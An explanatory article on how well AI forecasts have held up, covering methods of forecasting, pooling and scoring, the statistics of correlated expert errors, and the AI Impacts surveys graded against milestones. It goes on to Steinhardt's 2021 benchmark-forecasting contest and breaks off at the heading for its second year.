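# How accurate AI forecasts have been, and what happens when they rest on a few expert sources

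## How AI forecasts are made, scored and combined

An AI forecast is a claim about the future of artificial intelligence that people can later check against events. It may give the year machines will be able to do some kind of work, the score a system will reach on a test, or the probability that either will happen by a given date. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s. Governments now make policy, investors commit money and AI companies plan their research partly based on them.

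The most disputed forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because these definitions differ, two people can give dates decades apart while hardly disagreeing about how AI will develop.

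### Judgment, trends and models

Forecasters reach a number in roughly three ways: by judgment, by extending a trend, or by building a model. A forecaster who relies on judgment weighs what she knows and states a year or a probability. She may give reasons, but nobody else can retrace how she got from them to the number.

Forecasts that extend a trend are easier to inspect. The forecaster measures something that has changed at a regular rate and assumes it will continue to do so. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train leading AI models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 64 to 216, so even a well-measured trend can produce a wide range of forecasts. The method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also forecasts only the quantity measured, so using computation to forecast AGI still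 requires a judgment about how much computation is enough.

In a model, that judgment becomes a visible input. The modeller lists the quantities on which the answer depends, gives each a value or a range, and computes the result. The best-known example is Biological Anchors, a 2020 model that takes the computing power of the human brain as a reference point. Some inputs to such a model come from records, such as the price of chips. Others can't be looked up, so the modeller must estimate them or find an expert who will. Such an input is expert-sourced if it comes from expert judgment, or from a measurement that depends on expert judgment. One or two expert-sourced inputs may account for most of the answer, even though the finished forecast looks like a calculation throughout. Modellers usually check for this with a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how far the result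 moves. Sarma and colleagues judge that models projecting computing power are extremely sensitive to changes in their inputs.

### Questioning experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, defines expert elicitation as a family of formal methods for drawing out experts' judgments and combining them into probability estimates. The simplest method is a survey, in which each expert answers once, alone, and with no reward for accuracy. Surveys reach many people, but the replies depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, half the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a given probability, and the other half gave its probability after a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw replies. The first group's median reply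 put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. The second group's median was only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

Forecasting tournaments add an incentive to be accurate. Participants answer many questions that will resolve fairly soon, revise their answers as news comes in, and compete for rank and often for prizes. With enough questions, the organisers can tell skill from luck. A tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that some people consistently beat the rest. People with such records, mostly on politics and world events, are called "superforecasters". Prediction markets create a similar incentive through betting, and the price serves as the probability.

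However, market incentives weaken for distant events, because a bet on 2045 ties up the bettor's money until then. A rich trader can also easily move the price in a market with few traders. Organisers must write a question that somebody can settle, which generally means a narrower target than AGI. Narrower targets are easier to reach, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes market dates earlier than survey dates.

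The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963 and lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 AI experts in late 2025. Each expert rated 24 risks and gave reasons, then saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous expert, and exchanging reasons resolves disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently. The organisers write that their panel averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

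Elicitation of this kind also supplies the inputs to models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes risk models whose parameters come from a variant of Delphi called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The same group of experts estimates every parameter in a model, because thinking about one helps with the next. This is sensible, but a misconception shared by the group can then affect several parameters. Replacing or enlarging the group is also hard. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* complained that the procedures are expensive and that few people know both AI development and the relevant field of risk. They discussed experienced forecasters and language models as partial substitutes, but had doubts about both.

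### Pooling the answers

The organisers then combine the answers into one. A person's median forecast is the year or value that she thinks is equally likely to be too low or too high. A group's median is usually the middle answer. The mean, or ordinary average, works badly when the answers are in years, because nothing limits how large an answer can be. When the 2023 survey team asked how many years it would be before there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

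Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, since no probability exceeds 100%, but the average barely reflects differences between very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, so a tenfold drop in one forecast hardly changes the result. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converts the result back into a probability. For these pairs it gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But a single answer of zero makes the pooled forecast zero, and many of the curves fitted to the survey answers came so close to 0 or 1 that Adamczewski could not use this method. He settled on the median, though he rated his confidence that it improved on the average as "very low".

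Whatever rule is used to combine forecasts, a single year hides both the uncertainty in the pooled forecast and the disagreement among the people behind it. When Adamczewski combined the survey's questions about tasks and occupations, the median year for full automation was 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two such points. The experts' individual probabilities for 2048 also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60%.

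### Scoring

Anyone can grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance should happen. About four in five of her 80% intervals, the ranges she thought 80% likely to contain the true value, should contain it. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, equal to the long-run frequency of such events, is perfectly calibrated but does not show which events are more likely than others.

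The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.09.

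Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so tournament organisers can safely reward low scores. Suppose a class of events occurs 30% of the time. A forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.49 on three questions in ten and 0.09 on the other seven, for an average of 0.21. One who always says 10% averages 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to every question.

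A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Many scores may also be weaker evidence than they seem if the questions are related. For example, if ten questions all concern AI test results in the same year, one burst of progress can push all ten results in the same direction, so a forecaster who missed it has made something closer to one mistake than ten.

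### Forecasts without outcomes

These scoring methods don't yet work for AGI forecasts, because AGI has not arrived, and when it does there will be only one event to score. Readers therefore can't judge a forecast by its accuracy (how it turned out) and have to go by its credibility (the reasons there were to believe it beforehand). A forecast can have one without the other, since a careful forecaster can be unlucky and a model with a mistake in it can still predict the right year.

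Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts about AGI. They contrast asking whether an AI will score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 2025 with asking when AI will reach human-level general intelligence, a question with no fixed test or date. Wording the AGI question more precisely would not fully solve the problem, because a forecaster can do well over six months by assuming that recent trends will continue, but a forecast for 2040 depends largely on whether and when those trends stop. It is also unclear whose record should count. AI researchers know the subject but are not practised forecasters, while superforecasters are practised but lack expertise in AI. The RAND review finds no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other.

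The paper nevertheless recommends more tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because nothing else can give forecasters regular feedback. That seems right, though repeated failure on short-range questions is a better reason to distrust someone's long-range forecasts than success is to trust them.

Forecasts are also more credible when outsiders have checked them. According to the RAND review, influential AI forecasting models typically come from single teams or individuals, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors, or test how the answers change under other assumptions. Some models have drawn thoughtful criticism, but criticising an assumption is not the same as rerunning the calculation or building a rival model. The review compares the field with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups have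 refined their models over decades. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which its authors then checked. It is not a systematic review, so it could have missed some replications. A few published replications would be enough to refute its claim, but it cites none.

### The cost of shared sources

A forecast seems more reliable when a hundred experts, or several different methods, give similar dates than when it comes from one person. How much more reliable depends on whether the experts or methods would all be wrong together.

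Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the answer for sources whose errors are correlated, that is, for sources that tend to miss in the same direction. The simplest case needs only a little algebra. Let n people estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero in the long run, each error has variance s² (the average of its square), and any two errors have correlation r. The error of the group's average is the sum of the individual errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms that average s² each and n(n − 1) cross terms that average rs² each. After division by n², the variance of the group's error is

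(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the errors were independent, m people would achieve s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent estimates to which the n correlated ones are equivalent:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With n = 100 and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and m is about 3.3. A hundred experts are therefore equivalent to a little more than three independent ones. Asking a million would barely help, because m cannot exceed 1/r when r is positive, and here 1/r is 3.33.

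| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein found the result surprising enough to write a paper on the intuition behind it, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991). One explanation splits each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is her own. Averaging shrinks the individual parts towards zero and leaves the shared part unchanged. If the shared part has the same size for everyone, r is its fraction of the total variance.

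Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured how much averaging helps in a field with many known outcomes, using forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2023. For economic growth one quarter ahead, they estimated a correlation of about 0.8 between forecasters' errors. Averaging five forecasts cut the mean squared error to 84% of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen cut it only to about 82%. For inflation, the correlation was nearer 0.6 and averaging helped more, but most of the gain still came from the first five forecasters. At a correlation of 0.8, the survey's panel of about 40 economists is equivalent to roughly one and a quarter independent ones.

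Diebold and colleagues show that the same formula holds on average when correlations differ between pairs, as they do in any real group. It gives the average squared error of all possible groups of a given size from a panel, with the panel's average variance and average covariance in place of the common values. A particular group can still do better or worse than that average. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report an older result by Hogarth that adding an expert who thinks differently from the others can help more than adding the one with the best individual record.

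A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes errors average zero. If everyone's estimate is ten years too early for the same reason, averaging does not reduce that bias. The bias adds to the error the formula calculates, so the formula can make a group look more accurate than it is.

Broomell and Budescu attribute the similarity among experts to common data, similar training and similar methods. They also quote Morris's observation that open discussion and public reports increase the overlap. The rounds of the Delphi method may well improve each expert's answer, but they also make the answers less independent, so agreement in the last round is weaker confirmation than the same agreement would have been in the first.

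Experts' judgments can be similar without being wrong, though. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These describe how closely the experts' judgments track each other, whereas the formula concerns their errors. Two doctors who read the same blood test will agree just as closely whether the test makes them both right or both wrong. Even accurate shared information should count only once. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on pooling the views of experts who share evidence, deals with this problem. Suppose two experts have each seen ten trials of a device, and eight of the trials were the same. Together they have seen twelve trials, but anyone who treats their reports as separate evidence will count twenty.

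Economists can estimate r because they have decades of outcomes. For AGI there are none, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether their agreement comes from shared knowledge or shared error. The RAND review treats the movement of surveys, markets and models towards earlier dates as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. It also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors, and that apparent convergence may reflect "shared blind spots". Both points may be right, but how much weight the convergence deserves depends on how far the survey respondents, traders and modellers relied on the same few measurements and the same few people. Finding out requires tracing each forecast back to its inputs.

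## Predictions by AI researchers, from the 1950s to the 2024 survey

### The early record

The founders of AI gave dates for their predictions, and most of those dates have passed. In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, speaking also for his collaborator Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The two men had recently built one of the first AI programs, so few people knew the subject better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996. If that counts as an important theorem, both predictions came true about thirty years late.

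In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Neither goal was close to being met in 1985 or in the 1990s.

People remember such predictions partly because they failed, so a handful of them is a poor guide to how well experts predict in general. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They found 95 timelines for human-level AI in a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, the oldest from 1950. They reduced each timeline to a single year and compared how far away different groups had placed human-level AI. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable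 both from non-experts' predictions and from old predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, rechecked the data and noticed that no column recorded who was an expert. The column they had misread recorded how each person arrived at the prediction. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who cited experts, so the supposed non-experts included researchers who had backed their dates with a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the same people by occupation, it did find differences, with researchers who worked specifically on AGI tending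 to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

That correction removes one piece of evidence that experts' expertise is worthless, but it doesn't show that they predict well. Even after it, the predicted dates vary widely and tend to place AI about twenty years away. But people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it, so a collection of public statements probably leans towards early dates.

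A survey avoids this problem by asking people who would not otherwise have volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

Grace has since led the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team included six publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. It has kept the questions almost identical, so differences in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion.

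Two of the questions concern AI that can do everything people do. One asks about HLMI, which covers every task, and the other about "full automation of labour", which covers every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the dates by which the pooled answers reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
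|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

It may be that no respondent gave any of these dates, though they are often called medians. Each person's answers form three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents give years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and might answer 5, 20 and 60 years. The other half give probabilities, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years from the survey date.

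The team then turns each set of three points into a smooth curve F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. It uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from 0 towards 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters. If the respondent's points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the team picks the two parameters that minimise

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]².

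Finally it averages the n respondents' curves at each year,

[F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and publishes the year in which this average crosses 50%.

A curve with two adjustable parameters usually can't pass through three points, so the fit distorts some answers. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found a respondent who considered a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve put it at 99.98%. This cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Squared error barely penalises the distortion, because 0.9 and 0.9998 are only 0.1 apart. Adamczewski recommends a logarithmic penalty instead, which grows quickly as a curve approaches certainty, and also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. Neither change shifts the pooled dates much.

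Averaging has a bigger effect when respondents disagree sharply, as they do about full automation of labour. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near 100%. An average of 50% then describes a view that few of them hold. The pessimistic cluster also delays the dates at which the average reaches high probabilities. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, the chance of full automation of labour does not reach 80% until 2843.

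### Two wordings, seventy years apart

In 2023, respondents put HLMI 24 years away and full automation of labour 93 years away. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, no occupation should be left. The gap between the two forecasts was 104 years in 2022 and has exceeded sixty years in every survey for which Grace and colleagues give both dates.

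Some of the gap between the HLMI and labour forecasts may come from the questions that lead up to the date. Before the team asked about all occupations, it asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It also asked respondents to name an existing job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of a very hard job to automate may well give a later date than someone who hasn't. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common category of last job was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 of the written answers. The team also told respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science when they answered the HLMI question, but not when they answered the labour question. It suspects that some people took the labour question to be about adoption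 or physical work, although the team had told them to consider only feasibility.

Commentators disagree about what to do with the two dates. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the contrast "makes no sense" and attributes the HLMI answer to clearer thinking. Adamczewski pools both questions, which gives the 2073 date already mentioned, and notes that the press and other writers have reported the HLMI date far more often. The survey itself offers some support for the earlier date. The team asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI. But both estimates come from the same people, so the comparison tests their consistency more than their accuracy.

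In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the time until high-level machine intelligence, both in the raw answers and in the pooled forecast, which rose from 17 years to 34. The wording also affected forecasts of more ordinary milestones. When asked for the probability that machines could do the work of retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Of the respondents asked for years instead, about 85% said the probability would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

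A forecast date that doubles when the question is reversed cannot be precise to within a few years. A large sample can hide this. Grace and colleagues note that the uncertainty band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, not because opinions had converged. The band shows how much the average might change with another sample of researchers, but it doesn't account for the possibility that researchers as a group are wrong.

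### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also cover narrower tasks, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 survey included 32 such tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 answers in June 2023, with three judges ruling on at least some of the milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he found it hard to reach any conclusion "other than 'just right'" about whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. By his count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play poker well enough to win the World Series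 of Poker in 2019, and he judged both dates exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside the range between the years by which they had given it a 10% and a 90% chance. AI had still not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, though the experts had been 90% sure it would by then.

He then graded the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions. The result was much worse. These are some of the milestones, with his dates for when AI reached them:

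| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
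| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021.5 | 2027 | not by mid-2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by mid-2023 |

AI had reached nine milestones by June 2023, all before the median dates forecast in 2022. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Respondents also predicted the order of tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

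Together, these results don't support "just right" even for 2016. Nine of the 32 milestones had 2016 medians before the end of 2022. Of those nine, only poker arrived on time. Three were up to a year late, and five had not arrived when Alexander was writing: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, and laundry. The 2016 panel had therefore been too optimistic about the milestones that had come due. The early arrivals all had medians of 2026. In June 2023 such milestones could count as early but not yet as late, so the scoring date favoured early arrivals. If Alexander had done the same exercise at the end of 2021, he would have counted six overdue milestones and two early ones by his dates, and he would probably have concluded that the experts had been too optimistic.

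He acknowledges that his grades are also somewhat uncertain. He lists six early arrivals in the 2016 table, but in his 2022 table he marks two of them, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as not yet reached. The other four all involve producing text or code. Most of the overdue milestones involve games or physical work. The tally was even in mid-2023 because the forecasts were too optimistic about games and robots and not optimistic enough about language, and the two errors happened to be of similar size.

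The poor result for 2022 should also count for less than it seems to. Five of the nine milestones arrived with a single product, ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Failing to foresee one capable chatbot meant missing all five, so the misses are closer to one error than to five. On a strict reading of the survey's definition, though, the error is worse than Alexander suggests. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it within a year. OpenAI released a system with these abilities three months later, so the right answer was "already feasible".

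Three more of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would master poker eight years after the AI Pluribus had in fact beaten top professionals. They predicted that AI would be able to code quicksort in 2025, but it had done so in 2021. Alexander considers the excuse that the question misled respondents, since people don't expect to be asked when something will happen if it already has. But their predictions were just as far off for the ChatGPT milestones, which had not yet been reached when they were surveyed.

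Neither tally included mathematics, because in 2023 AI had not reached the mathematical milestones and their forecast dates were still far off. The largest misses are now in mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The 2016 forecast was therefore about forty years too late, and the 2022 forecast about eleven.

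### How the answers moved

The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059, the figure before small corrections to the code.) Then, in little more than a year, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Among respondents who supplied years, a shift in HLMI dates that large would have been very unlikely if opinion had not changed (p = 0.0001). The wider invitation list did not cause the shift, since researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

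A large revision can be reasonable when forecasters learn something new, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Still, if 2047 was a fair estimate in October 2023, the estimate from summer 2022 was 13 years too late. The dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys changed much less. They came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the difference is that near-term dates have less room to move. ChatGPT may also have changed researchers' general mood about AI more than their view of any particular task.

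Grace and colleagues compared the dates predicted for 18 tasks in 2016 and 2022 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Alexander connects this with "Platt's law", a joking rule named after Charles Platt, that people always predict advanced AI about thirty years from when they are asked. The median date shift was three years. It would have been six if respondents had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, and zero if they had kept to fixed dates and learned nothing new.

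One fairly simple explanation for why the 2016 survey looked so much better is that respondents in both 2016 and 2022 gave conventional timelines, a few years for tasks that sounded easy and five to ten for those that sounded harder. In 2016, those timelines happened to end near the dates when language models took off. By 2022, AI was close to doing the same tasks, so the same timelines were too long.

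The December 2024 survey seems to contain another case. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers this fourth round. One question asked when AI would solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports a median of about 2054. In 2023 the pooled answer had been 27 years, or 2050. After a year of rapid progress, respondents still put the goal just under thirty years away. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

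Even if the solution holds up, a success in 2026 is compatible with a median forecast of 2054. If the chance of success were the same every year and added up to 50% over thirty years, it would be about 4% in the first 21 months. Events with a 4% probability do happen, and this was one question out of many. It also had fewer answers than the size of the survey suggests. In 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people judged each one. With the same design in 2024, roughly 160 people would have answered the question about famous problems. But bad luck is a poor explanation, because hundreds of other results in the same period show that researchers had misjudged the whole area of mathematics.

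### Response rate, wording or effort

The most common complaint about the surveys is their low response rate. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that a 15% response rate invites bias because researchers who aren't worried about AI may never open the invitation. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that the invitation does not mention risk, that respondents are paid about $50, and that 95% of those who answer any question reach the final page. Grace also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, she expected a rate of around 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people.

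Most of that defence concerns estimates of human extinction. For dates, the direction of any bias matters. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people would presumably give dates that are too early, whereas the large misses since 2022 have been too late. The one relevant bias that AI Impacts has measured would make the dates too late, but only slightly. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. If they make up a share a of all the researchers invited, their share of the respondents is 0.84a. Restoring the missing 0.16a would bring an average date forward by 0.16a × 11 years, which is less than two years whatever the value of a. The non-respondents may differ in ways that nobody has measured,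 but they could have foreseen what happened only if they expected far faster progress than their colleagues did.

Question wording explains much of the disagreement within a survey but very little of the error. The questions stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, so wording cannot have caused the 13-year shift. Alexander's milestone dates also appear to come from respondents who were asked for years. That wording yields earlier answers, yet in 2022 those answers were still too late.

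The remaining possible explanation is that respondents put little thought into each number. The survey takes about 15 minutes, payment does not depend on accuracy, and nobody tells respondents how they did. A specialist in robot arms may get questions about poker and pop songs. Only 10% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. The numbers also look like quick guesses. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 medians from 2016 lie exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 lie exactly five years ahead and another six exactly ten. Rounding is reasonable when respondents are unsure, but if half the tasks get the same date, the answers give little indication of which will come first. That fits the very low correlation between the expected order and the real one.

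Low effort does not fully explain the errors, because careless guesses should miss in both directions, and the 2022 forecasts all missed in the same direction. The respondents seem to have shared a sense of how fast AI normally moves, formed over careers in which it had moved more slowly. In the 2022 survey, 56% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, while 18% said the first half, but they apparently did not account for this acceleration in their dates. Averaging does not remove a shared error of this kind, so inviting another 10,000 researchers would not have reduced it.

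Grace writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and suggests treating them as rough estimates that call for closer analysis. The surveys remain the best record of what AI researchers believe, and they show that many take the prospect of human-level AI seriously. But their forecasts of particular capabilities have done badly since 2022. If the main reason is lack of effort, people who compete for prizes and spend weeks on similar questions should do clearly better, but the extra effort may not help them much if the cause is a shared idea of the normal pace of progress.

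## Forecasting tournaments begun in 2021 and 2022

Two forecasting tournaments that began in 2021 and 2022 give an idea of how much prizes and extra time help. Some of their questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and anyone can look up AI's scores on them to check the forecasts.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Contestants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks he had chosen, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution instead of a single number, so he could check whether each result fell within the range they considered likely.

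Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the AI has to produce the answer instead of picking one from a list. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best AI in 2021 scored 6.9%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Guessing would score 25%, and the language model GPT-3 had scored 44%. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 covers actions in video, and the contest's version of CIFAR-10 uses images altered to fool the AI.

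Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, compared the contestants' central forecasts with the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the contestants' 90% intervals. That alone is fairly weak evidence of bad forecasting, because if the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results unrelated, two or more would have fallen outside about 5% of the time. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper note in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the contestants had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

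The contestants were also unlucky with the date. Google published Minerva, the model that set the MATH record, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better. The forecasts for later years would have looked no better, because the contestants expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Minerva had almost reached the 2025 figure by 2022.

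Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters or paid them too little. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, which he put at about $80 per participant. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast distribution could be. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. Minerva's 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

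Eli Lifland, a contestant who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that software allowing wider distributions would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval.

Lifland's *Personal Forecasting Retrospective* (2022) reports that he finished 70th of 146, slightly above average, although he missed badly on two questions, as did the rest of the crowd. A ranking only compares contestants with one another, so it can't show an error they all made.

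Steinhardt thinks machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contestants, but no researcher seems to have published a forecast that could settle the question. He wrote in 2021 that the contestants' forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and his impression was that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The researchers who created the benchmark had also warned that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. This makes his guess plausible, though it rests mostly on what one professor remembered of his colleagues' opinions.

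### The second year

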